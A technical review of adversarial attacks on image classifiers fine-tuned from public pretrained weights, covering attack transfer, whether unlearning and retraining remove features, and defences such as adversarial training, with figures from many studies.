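Attacks can transfer even when the attacker's network and the target have learned different classes from different pictures. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues formed 30 broad classes from ImageNet, such as "bird" and "big cat", then trained the attacker's networks on half of them and the target networks on the other half. The attacker's two networks and the six targets all had different architectures, so no target could share weights with the attacker's networks.

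The attacker wanted the target model to give a particular wrong answer, but the surrogate models had no class for that answer. To find a substitute, the attacker ran pictures from the surrogates' classes through the target and recorded its answers. If the target classified most lizards as snakes, for example, the attacker used "lizard" in place of "snake". The attacker then changed other pictures, by up to 16 brightness levels, until the surrogates' internal features resembled those of a lizard.

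With the best substitutes, the attack produced the chosen answer about two thirds of the time. Adding small-vehicle features made the target classify 65.3% of pictures as "large vehicle", and adding spaniel features made it classify 69.2% as some other kind of dog. The attack caused an error of any kind on 42.5% to 75.8% of pictures, depending on the pair of classes, while an attack on the surrogates' final scores, with the same limit, did so on only 24.5% to 31.6%. The choice of attack therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of class.

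In a harder version, the attacker had all the dogs and the target had all the cats and vehicles. The feature attack still caused errors on 43.8% to 60.8% of pictures, but its best success rate for forcing a chosen answer fell to 44.8%. That attack used "train" in place of "large vehicle", and its success rate ranged from 35.2% to 57.7% across the six architectures. Inkawhich and colleagues also used ImageNet surrogates to attack networks trained on Places365, a scene dataset. Those attacks caused errors on 75.6% to 94.8% of pictures, although the two datasets share a few classes and one of the three targets had the same architecture as a surrogate.

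Evidently, an attacker doesn't need the target's training pictures, but the attack is harder without pictures that have similar features. All the classes in the main experiment came from ImageNet, so the photographs had similar origins and the animals and objects shared many visible parts.

More overlap in training data does not always make attacks transfer better. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) varied the proportions of shared images and shared classes separately. On two small datasets, attacks generally succeeded more often with more overlap, but in one CIFAR-10 case from the same experiments, they worked better with no overlap than with complete overlap. On larger datasets, results varied more from run to run when there was less overlap.

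### What more knowledge is worth

Attacks on detectors with frozen backbones give the clearest measure of how much knowing the exact weights helps an attacker. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of computer-generated pictures that use CLIP, Swin (another transformer) or DINOv2. The attacker knows the backbone's weights but not the head. The attacker collects real and generated pictures, trains a small classifier on the backbone's features to tell them apart, and then uses PGD to alter a picture so that this classifier mislabels it, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack turned into errors.

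| Backbone the attacker used | CLIP detector | Swin detector | DINOv2 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| CLIP or Swin, not the detector's own | about 56% | about 56% | 8% to 10% |
| DINOv2, not the detector's own | 31% | 28% | – |

Knowing the right backbone raised the success rate on CLIP and Swin by over 40 percentage points compared with the better of the two wrong backbones. These figures are for one training dataset and known training settings. When the attacker trained the add-on on different real and generated pictures, success on the CLIP detector fell from 100% to 85%, and it fell to 70% when the attacker did not know how the developer had varied the training pictures. Using the wrong backbone with the right dataset gave only about 56%, so for this detector, knowing the weights helped the attacker more than knowing the data.

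Changing the backbone changes the architecture, weights and pre-training together, so the table does not show which of these matters. Musso and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer well between CLIP and Swin because their pre-training is similar. That is doubtful, because they also describe CLIP as learning to match pictures with text and Swin as often relying on textures learned from labels.

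They credit DINOv2's resistance to its training on both whole pictures and patches, and to extra tokens that reduce erratic activity. But even with full access to the DINOv2 detector, PGD succeeded on only 62% of pictures, whereas it normally fools an undefended network almost every time. They ran PGD for only 14 steps, so a longer or better-designed attack might find weaknesses that this one missed. The 8% to 10% figure suggests that attacks from CLIP or Swin will fail on DINOv2, but it doesn't show that DINOv2 is safe.

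Full fine-tuning makes the exact weights less useful to an attacker, but Arakelyan and colleagues concluded that knowing only the backbone's weights was as useful as knowing every other detail of the training. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes their test, in which the attacker who lacked the weights used surrogates trained with the same settings as the targets except for the batch size. But the surrogates and targets all started from the same public ResNet-50, so even this attacker was using the target's starting weights. An attacker without them would probably have done worse, so the comparison may understate how useful the weights are.

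How much knowing the dataset helps an attacker depends on the attack. In the deepfake experiment, having the target's fakes added only 3 points to AutoAttack but 19 to CW-EOT. Knowing the kind of pictures and task used in pre-training helped both attacks, and a developer is more likely to reveal that than to publish the fine-tuning data.

The architecture alone usually helps an attacker less than the weights do, though it did help in the CLIP comparison. It may be most useful as a clue to which weights the classifier uses. Developers tend to download their weights from a few well-known sources, so an attacker who learns that a classifier is a ResNet-50 has only a short list of weight files to try.

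## Do unlearning or retraining without the data remove the features?

Unlearning usually stops a classifier from predicting a deleted class, but in most tests the backbone's features still separate that class from the others. Retraining without the class sometimes removes more of this information, but even a retrained network can often recognise the class once it has a new head, because it learns many of the same features from the remaining pictures. Researchers have measured this in some detail since 2025, but they have hardly tested how well attacks transfer to unlearned or retrained classifiers.

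### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning gives the same result as training without the deleted data. Because training is partly random, *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) defines a method as exact if its models follow the same distribution as models trained without that data.

The simplest exact method is to retrain the whole network without the deleted pictures. SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), retrains only the parts that those pictures affected. The developer splits the training set into shards and each shard into slices, then trains a separate model on each shard, with no information exchanged between models. The developer adds one slice at a time and saves the model's weights before each addition. The finished classifier combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.

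Suppose 50,000 pictures fill five shards of ten slices each, and someone asks the developer to delete a picture in the seventh slice of the third shard. The developer removes the picture, loads the weights saved just before the third model trained on that slice, and retrains the model from there. The other four models weren't trained on the picture, so they don't change. SISA saves much less retraining when the request covers a whole class. If the developer assigned pictures at random, nearly every slice will contain some of that class, and the developer has to retrain all five models almost from the beginning.

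*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that on complex tasks, SISA needs help from methods such as transfer learning. If all five models start from public ImageNet weights, SISA can exactly remove the influence of a picture in the target data, but not that of the ImageNet pictures. *Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning* (2024) also treats the source dataset as fixed and handles only deletions from the target data.

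Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights instead. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. In the version in *UNO* (2025), a paper on image generators, the software takes a batch of $B$ pictures from the data to be deleted, averages the gradient of the loss over them, and adds a multiple of it to the weights. For a classifier, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \text{loss}(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

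Here $\eta$ is the step size. Ordinary training subtracts this term, so adding it makes the network worse on these pictures. The software repeats the step a fixed number of times.

Gradient ascent can easily damage the other classes too, so NegGrad+ combines it with ordinary training on the remaining pictures. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes several alternatives. Random Label trains the network on the deleted pictures with random labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those pictures. SCRUB trains the network to give different outputs from its original version on the deleted pictures and similar outputs on the rest.

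### How a class can vanish from the answers alone

Gradient ascent can make a class disappear by changing only the head. Suppose a picture has features $h$ and the network gives its correct class $k$ a probability of $p_k$. With the usual loss for classifiers, one step on this picture changes the head's weights for that class to

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta\,(1-p_k)\,h$$

Unlearning turns the head's weights away from the features of pictures the network used to recognise. For example, if cat pictures have features (1, 0), dog pictures have (0, 1), and the head uses the same pairs as its weights, a cat picture scores 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". If unlearning changes the cat weights to (−1, 0), the picture scores −1 for "cat" and still scores 0 for "dog", so the network answers "dog". But cat and dog pictures still have different features, so a new head could separate them as well as the old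 one did.

Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised network, in which all pictures of a class have identical features and the classes lie as far apart as possible. If gradient ascent doesn't change those features, the deleted class's weights end up pointing exactly opposite to its features. In real networks, they found that unlearning moved the head's weights for the deleted class away from that class's average features, but barely moved the other classes' weights away from theirs.

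They also ran seven unlearning methods on only the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. All seven reduced accuracy on one deleted class to 0.01% or less and kept it above 93% on the others. Unlearning research usually treats low accuracy on the deleted class as the sign of success, but these networks kept all their features because the backbone hadn't changed.

This is a particular problem for published weights, because a developer who adapts them discards the old head. If unlearning changed only the head, the remaining weights are identical to the originals.

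### What a new head recovers

A linear probe tests what is left in the backbone. As in fixed-feature transfer, researchers train only a new head, here on data that includes the deleted class, and measure how well it recognises that class. The table shows Gao and colleagues' results after deleting one class. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. SVD removes feature directions linked to the deleted class, and UNSIR damages the weights for that class with specially made noise, then repairs the rest.

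| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 60.8% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% | 46.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 58.0% |
| SVD | 61.8% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| Random Label | 92.5% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.0% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 73.6% | 61.2% |

With their own heads, the retrained and unlearned networks had classified at most 3.8% of these pictures correctly.

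The retrained networks had never seen the deleted class, yet their features separated it well, and on CIFAR-100 they did so better than the original network's features. Features that distinguish nine classes are often good enough to distinguish a tenth, and the new head is itself trained on the deleted pictures. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network has kept something from those pictures. The new head may also gain accuracy on the deleted class at the expense of the others. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the retrained network's accuracy on the remaining classes from 94.7% to 90.5%.

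How unlearning compared with retraining depended on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, all six unlearning methods left the class easier to recognise than retraining did. Three of the six did so on CIFAR-10, and none did on CIFAR-100.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran a similar probe on a ResNet-18 after deleting one CIFAR-10 class. With a new head, the original network scored 98.2% on that class, and the network retrained without it scored 45.1%. The unlearning method SCRUB came close to retraining, at 46.0%. Four other methods scored between 70% and 83%, although they too had reduced accuracy on the class to almost zero with the old head. The retrained score is much lower than in Gao and colleagues' test, perhaps because Yong and colleagues trained the new head for only ten epochs at a low learning rate. Their CIFAR-10 networks also started from weights pre-trained on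 CIFAR-100, so even the retrained ones had inherited features.

Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on five pictures of the deleted class and counted the epochs until accuracy on it reached 90%.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
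| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class faster than the retrained networks and did less damage to the other classes. This is better evidence of leftover knowledge than a high probe score alone, although it comes from only three runs per method. SCRUB's recovery was useless because the network lost every other class. Amnesiac never recovered the class, even though a probe had recognised it in 74.7% of pictures, so the two tests can give conflicting results for the same method.

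Someone with only the unlearned weights can sometimes restore the deleted class without any images. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, feed random feature values directly into the head. For each remaining class, they use the values that the head most confidently assigns to it as examples. They label the least confident values as the deleted class, then retrain the head on both groups while keeping the backbone frozen.

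On CIFAR-10, this procedure restored average accuracy on the deleted class to 96.2% after unlearning with the Bad Teacher method and to 95.2% after unlearning with DELETE. Accuracy on the other classes fell by about four points. Accuracy on the deleted class reached 33.2% after unlearning with SCRUB, 23.1% with NegGrad+, and 32.7% in networks retrained without the class.

A network retrained without the deleted class never learned it, so restored knowledge can't explain its 32.7%. Dehghani and colleagues found that pictures of the deleted class tend to get low-confidence answers, so the new class may partly be collecting unfamiliar pictures. That wouldn't explain why Bad Teacher and DELETE did so much better, unless these methods made the network's confidence especially low on the deleted class.

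The difference from retraining was much smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, where only Random Label and Bad Teacher allowed more recovery on average than retraining (39.4%). The paper's main comparison uses the class where each method most exceeded retraining, and by that measure all ten methods allowed more recovery.

Unlearning can remove information from the backbone if it cannot simply adjust the head instead. Gao and colleagues fixed each class's head weights to the average features of its pictures. This lowered the probe score for UNSIR on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 31.2%, while accuracy on the other classes was still about 92%. They report that the change consistently leaves less information than retraining, but their figures include exceptions. With Random Label, the probe score was still 85.7%, and the network still classified 80.7% of the "deleted" class's pictures correctly without a probe.

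*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) instead froze the old head and let the methods change only the backbone. One method, Boundary Expand, then performed much worse overall, which suggests that it had relied on changing the head.

Most of these tests used small images and covered only the deleted class. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, designed a larger-scale test, closer to transfer learning, in which the deleted classes resemble the classes of a new task. They warn that tests based only on a network's outputs can give a false sense of security.

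### Retraining on altered pictures

A publisher can also alter the dataset and train new weights from scratch. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found 562,626 faces in 17% of the pictures in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They trained 15 architectures on the original pictures, on copies with blurred faces, and on copies with grey boxes over the faces. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.4% with blurring and to 69.1% with boxes. Accuracy fell much more for objects that people hold or wear near the face, such as harmonicas and masks.

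The altered pictures were also about as good for pre-training. The table shows the ResNet-18 results after fine-tuning. The first two rows give accuracy. The CelebA row gives mean average precision, also out of 100, after training on 5,000 faces.

| New task | No pre-training | Original faces | Blurred faces | Covered faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| SUN (scenes) | 36.9 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
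| CelebA (face attributes) | 45.1 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

The CelebA results varied more between architectures. Blurring lowered AlexNet's score from 55.5 to 50.7 but raised ResNet-50's from 42.8 to 50.9. Yang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches general low-level features and fine-tuning teaches the face features. This would explain why blurring lowers performance so little, but it would also mean that most of what developers inherit from ImageNet remains after blurring. The altered dataset still shows people's bodies and clothes, and 83% of its pictures are unchanged. Yang and colleagues did not measure inherited biases or resistance to attack.

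Retraining did change how some pictures were labelled. Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies look almost identical, and most of their pictures contain no human faces. Yet after training on pictures with blurred faces, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.0% for Eskimo dogs and rose from 46.3% to 63.2% for huskies, because the new networks chose the husky label more often. Two networks can therefore be equally useful for transfer and still label many pictures differently.

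Replacing the whole dataset is a more drastic option. Yang and colleagues report that Asano and colleagues collected a set of unlabelled pictures without people for pre-training. Networks trained on such a set should have much weaker features that depend on people, but they can still learn fur, wheels and edges from pictures of animals and objects.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, removed whole classes from ImageNet before pre-training. They trained 7,540 networks on random selections of classes and adapted them to new tasks, mainly with frozen backbones. The influence of a source class $C$ on a target picture $t$ is the average difference that including the class makes:

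$$\text{Infl}[C \to t] = \mathbb{E}[f(t;S) \mid C \subset S] - \mathbb{E}[f(t;S) \mid C \not\subset S]$$

Here $S$ is the selection of source classes and $f(t;S)$ is the probability the adapted network assigns to the correct answer. A negative value means the source class makes the network more likely to misclassify this picture.

Removing the most harmful classes from the pre-training data raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 87.6% on pets. These are the best results after trying different numbers of removed classes, so they may be slightly optimistic. The adapted networks often mistook the dog in one CIFAR-10 picture for a horse, and the most harmful source class for this picture was "sorrel horse". Networks pre-trained without that class classified the picture correctly more often. Retraining can therefore weaken an unwanted feature if the publisher finds the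 class mainly responsible for it.

### Features that many pictures teach

A feature that many classes support is harder to remove. ImageNet has over 100 dog breeds. Jain and colleagues expected that removing one breed would make little difference to an adapted network but that removing them all might change its features a great deal, so they removed classes in random groups instead of one at a time.

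Classes that seem unrelated to the target task can also provide useful features. When Jain and colleagues kept only hand-picked ImageNet classes relevant to the task, accuracy at recognising car models fell from 39.6% to 21.7%. Some of this loss probably came from having fewer training pictures. But they also found that the "starfish" class influenced predictions for CIFAR-10 pictures with similar shapes, and that "rapeseed" influenced predictions for yellow-green ones.

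The probe results of Gao and colleagues also suggest that retraining removes more of the features when several classes are left out together. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks retrained without one class scored 46.4%, and those retrained without 20 scored 30.4%. The original network scored 60.8% and 66.1% on the same classes. On CIFAR-100, the retrained networks' score fell from 85.2% with one class missing to 60.9% with ten classes missing from two related groups. Removing related classes together leaves fewer pictures from which a network can learn the features those classes shared.

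A quirk shared across classes is even harder to delete. Salman and colleagues found that putting a yellow square on even a small share of ImageNet's dog pictures biased adapted networks, so deleting most of the pictures with the square might leave the bias in place. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the influence of particular examples ("untraining") from removing a behaviour ("unlearning"). The paper lists as an open question how much of the data behind a behaviour a developer needs to identify for unlearning to work. Untraining is enough for a person who asks for her photograph to be deleted, but a developer worried about an inherited weakness needs unlearning, and usually doesn't know which pictures caused the weakness.

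### What this means for attacks

No published study seems to have measured how often ordinary adversarial examples made on a classifier also fool an unlearned copy or a version retrained without the deleted data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), which studies slightly altered images that unlearned and retrained networks classify differently, calls the link with attack transfer largely unexplored. Other researchers have attacked unlearned networks directly. *RUB* (2025) found that class unlearning was much less resistant to attempts to recover deleted knowledge on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) attacked unlearned CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and found that their robustness depended on how far the original training had gone. Neither result shows whether an attack computed on the old public weights would still work.

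If unlearning changes only the head, attacks such as PAP and DTA must work as before. They disturb the backbone's features without using the head, so an altered picture disturbs those features in exactly the same way before and after unlearning. Methods that also edit the backbone may weaken these attacks, but the edits target the deleted class and the network still starts from the public weights, so much of the vulnerability probably survives unless the edits are large.

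Retraining starts from new random weights, so it should remove weaknesses that were accidents of the old ones. Weaknesses that come from useful but fragile patterns in the data are likely to return if the remaining pictures contain the same patterns. In Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), two simple classifiers trained on different subsets of handwritten threes and sevens learned similar weights, and so would have similar adversarial examples. Larger networks are less predictable. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that separately trained models share many of the directions in which changing an input can fool them, though attacks do not always transfer.

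If deleting a class leaves no close relative of it in the training data, attacks meant to make the classifier choose that class may mostly fail, but they can still cause other errors. When Inkawhich and colleagues used boat features instead of train features against networks that shared no classes with their own, the share of pictures classified as "large vehicle" fell from 44.8% to 6.3%. The boat attack still caused errors on 48.0% of pictures.

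There is also evidence that attacks can fail to transfer between closely related networks. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), researchers planted a "trapdoor" in a network, a hidden weakness that attracts attacks and makes them easier to detect. They then unlearned the trapdoor in a copy and used that copy to make adversarial examples. Across six attacks and four models, these examples fooled the network with the trapdoor at most 6.7% of the time. Examples made on the original network, before the trapdoor was added, fooled it at most 3% of the time. Trapdoors deliberately change how a network responds to attacks, so ordinary class unlearning may have a much smaller effect. Still, the result means that a shared origin doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer, and only a direct test would show how well attacks made on public weights work after unlearning.

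## Which defences protect a model built on public weights?

Adversarial training is the defence with the best evidence, whether the publisher uses it during pre-training or the developer uses it during adaptation. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and it protects mainly against the kind and size of change used in training. Another defence trains a new network to imitate the public one without starting from its weights. This blocked one published attack almost completely, but the attacker in that test did not account for the defence. Keeping the backbone secret is an even weaker defence, because an attacker can often work out which backbone a developer used.

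A defence that stops attackers who have only the public weights may do nothing against attackers who have the finished model or can build a close copy of it.

### Adversarially trained backbones

In adversarial training, the network learns from the worst version of each picture that the attacker's limit allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

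The training software approximates the inner maximum with a few PGD steps, then updates the weights as usual. With ten steps, training takes about ten times as much computation, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of robust fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using adversarial training with a ResNet-18. The table shows average percentage accuracy across their seven target datasets. They attacked the finished models using ten-step PGD, with changes limited to half a brightness level.

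| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 90.2 | 16.7 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 84.7 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 77.7 | 65.1 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| Adversarial | Steepness penalty | 85.1 | 76.4 |

Robust pre-training alone gave most of the benefit and lowered clean accuracy by less than six points on average. The drop varied widely, from nothing on CIFAR-10 to 19.4 points on cars (81.3% to 61.9%). The steepness penalty in the last row discourages the features from changing much when the pixels change only slightly. It gave the highest average accuracy under attack, with almost no further loss of clean accuracy.

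The attacker in this test had full access to the defended network, so the results apply to attackers who know the defence. But PGD missed many weaknesses of the undefended networks in the same study, and the comparison of defences does not include the stronger AutoAttack, so the true accuracies under attack may be much lower.

Zheng and colleagues tested larger changes, of up to ten levels, on XCiT, a transformer that another team had adversarially trained on ImageNet against changes of up to eight. They computed the attacks on the public XCiT weights and tried them on fine-tuned versions. Error rates stayed well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA, whereas DTA had averaged over 90% on ordinary backbones. LoRA's error rate was almost ten points higher than full fine-tuning's, although clean accuracy was similar.

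*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), which introduced the AdvEncoder attack, reported that an adversarially trained ImageNet backbone only slightly weakened the attack's universal perturbation on CIFAR-10, and a stronger perturbation still succeeded. The patch version of the attack, which heavily changes one part of the picture, was unaffected. This is unsurprising, because adversarial training that allows only small changes to each pixel does not expose the network to large changes in a few pixels. Removing 10% to 70% of the network's weights, a common way to shrink a model, did not stop AdvEncoder either.

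Whether a developer should choose a robust backbone depends on how much further training they can do. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared 40 backbones on six datasets, using two forms of adversarial training and three adaptation methods, for a total of 1,440 combinations. It tested the resulting models against AutoAttack and ordinary image damage such as blur. Robust backbones were clearly best when the developer trained only the head or fine-tuned for just five epochs. After 50 epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning, convolutional networks with ordinary pre-training on large labelled datasets often did best.

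This comparison somewhat favours the ordinary backbones. All five robust backbones were pretrained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, while many of the ordinary ones were also pretrained on the much larger full version. The robust backbones may have done worse because of their smaller dataset.

### How the backbone limits the classifier

If small changes to a picture barely move a backbone's features, a simple head on top of it cannot be very fragile. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turned this idea into a bound. Let $g(x)$ be the features of a picture, $W_j$ the head's weights for class $j$, and $f(x)_j$ that class's score. An attack cannot change the predicted class $y$ if every allowed change $\delta$ satisfies

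$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x)\rVert_2 \ \le\ \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\lVert W_y - W_j\rVert_2}$$

Suppose the head's weights are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and a picture has features (3, 1). The scores are 3 and 1, so "cat" leads by 2. Dividing this lead by the distance between the two sets of weights, about 1.41, also gives about 1.41. If no allowed change to the picture moves its features further than 1.41, the answer stays "cat".

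A second result limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. With the usual loss for classifiers, the increase is at most twice the product of the backbone's sensitivity and the length of the longest row of head weights. Sensitivity is the furthest an attack can move a picture's features, averaged over all pictures. A developer can estimate it from unlabelled pictures before training a head. The table shows the results when the team froze adversarially trained backbones and added new heads. The last column gives the share of test pictures that met the condition above.

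| Source and target data | Sensitivity | Clean | Attacked | Met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image (scenes) | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
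| ImageNet to Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The ImageNet backbone had a sensitivity of only 1.27 on ImageNet but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where its robustness disappeared completely. A backbone that is robust on the data it was trained on may therefore be fragile on a developer's own pictures, especially if they look very different from the source data.

The bound shows that low sensitivity limits the damage an attack can do, but high sensitivity does not prove that the classifier is fragile, because the features may move in directions that don't affect the head's output. The bound is also very loose. For ImageNet to CIFAR-10, it allows the average loss to rise by about 60, while the actual rise was 4.1. Nobody can calculate exactly how far the features can move in a large network, so researchers use an attack to search for the furthest movement. The attack may miss a larger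 one, so an image that seems to meet the condition has no strict guarantee.

Sensitivity scores also can't be compared across backbones, because some networks produce larger feature values than others. On Intel Image, the ImageNet backbone had a higher sensitivity score than the CIFAR-100 backbone but kept far more of its accuracy under attack.

Full fine-tuning changes the features, so a score measured beforehand no longer applies and the developer has to measure again. On CIFAR-10, ordinary full fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 backbone raised clean accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but cut accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%. With the ImageNet backbone, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 38.4%. Nern and colleagues found no link between sensitivity before fine-tuning and robustness after it.

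### Robust backbones as surrogates

Publishing a robust backbone can also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet, with changes of up to two brightness levels per pixel. It then tested how well attacks transferred from four of the small architectures (the surrogates) to eight larger ones (the targets), using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 levels. The table shows the targets' average accuracy.

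| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected the targets fairly well against attacks from ordinary surrogates, but attacks from robust surrogates left them with lower accuracy than the undefended targets. The researchers suggest that robust networks share weaknesses because they all learn to rely on recognisable parts of objects, such as an ostrich's head and legs. They base this on maps of the pixels that mattered to the networks, but show only a few examples.

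Ordinary surrogates were sometimes better than robust ones for attacking ordinary networks. Attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced a larger DenseNet's accuracy to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for the robust version. Ordinary surrogates also did better within the EfficientNet and Vision Transformer families. An attacker who knows which ordinary weights a developer started from would probably do better to use those weights than an unrelated robust model.

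A developer who starts from a robust public backbone faces the least favourable combination in the table, and the attacker also has the same weights. Zheng and colleagues tested this combination with XCiT, and most predictions survived the attack. The difference could come from the smaller attack limit, the stronger adversarial training or the attack itself. *Defense That Attacks* included no fine-tuned targets and only one training limit, so it gives little reason to avoid robust backbones, but it does mean that developers should include robust surrogates when testing a model.

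### Adversarial training during adaptation

Most public backbones have had only ordinary pre-training, so developers who want robustness usually have to add it themselves. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the obvious method, fine-tuning against full-strength attacks from the first epoch, often fails. The network may learn almost nothing about the new task for many epochs, and classifiers with longer delays end up performing worse. With perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy began to rise only around epoch 10 on a set of everyday objects, around epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft.

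Their remedy is to start with ordinary fine-tuning and then gradually raise the limit to its full value. They tested it with six ordinary backbones on five datasets. The table shows some of the results at a limit of 4/255.

| Backbone and task | Fixed limit: clean | Fixed limit: attacked | Rising limit: clean | Rising limit: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (transformer), cars | 4.9% | 3.0% | 86.7% | 58.6% |
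| Vision Transformer, aircraft | 6.4% | 2.8% | 58.6% | 13.2% |
| Swin, birds | 72.3% | 41.9% | 82.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-50, dogs | 57.1% | 19.8% | 69.1% | 15.9% |
| Average of all 30 combinations | 38.2% | 20.6% | 76.2% | 36.0% |

The large average gain comes mainly from improving combinations that had failed almost completely. In nine of the 30 cases, accuracy under attack was slightly or moderately lower with the rising limit. Clean accuracy improved every time, so a developer may still prefer the rising limit. At 8/255, the method again prevented most failures, but the Vision Transformer kept only 6.7% accuracy on aircraft under attack.

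The choice of loss matters too. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, trains the network to classify the clean picture correctly and adds a penalty if its output changes under attack:

$$\text{loss}(f(x),y) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked picture, KL measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, TRADES did better overall than the standard method, especially with large backbones, and full fine-tuning did better than training the head alone. The benchmark covered small target datasets and networks of up to about 90 million weights.

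*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) proposes defending CLIP by finetuning it on its original task, matching pictures to captions, using adversarial versions of the pictures. After this training on 100,000 captioned web pictures, one version of CLIP averaged 56.1% clean accuracy over 14 datasets and 33.6% under AutoAttack at a limit of 1/255. Changes of a single brightness level removed two fifths of the defended model's accuracy, so it would probably offer little protection against the ten-level attacks that researchers build from public weights.

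A developer worried only about those attacks can train on them. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on CIFAR-10 using adversarial examples from either PAP or their own attack, DTA, with perturbations limited to 4/255. They tested the classifiers with a limit of 10/255. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

| Backbone | No defence, DTA attack | PAP training, DTA attack | DTA training, DTA attack | PAP training, clean | DTA training, clean |
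|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 8.1% | 26.3% | 87.8% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| MAE | 10.1% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| DINO | 25.2% | 24.4% | 88.1% | 98.3% | 89.1% |

Training on DTA examples also protected against PAP, with accuracies of 90% to 94%. Training on PAP examples protected against DTA only for MAE, the only backbone on which PAP is a strong attack. Training on a weak attack can therefore make a model seem more robust than it is. For AugReg and DINO, clean accuracy was seven to nine points lower with DTA training than with PAP training.

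The gains are impressive, but the test used only attacks generated from the original public weights. An attacker who knew about the defence could download the same weights, fine-tune them on DTA examples and use that copy to generate attacks on the defended model. The published results don't cover this approach or a direct attack on the defended model, and they come from a single easy dataset.

Gen-AF, from *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), is designed to keep useful features during adversarial fine-tuning. Its first stage uses a small learning rate for the backbone and limits how far an attack can move a picture's features relative to those of other pictures. The second stage adapts the network further. Preserving the features should help accuracy on clean pictures, but it also keeps the model close to weights that the attacker has.

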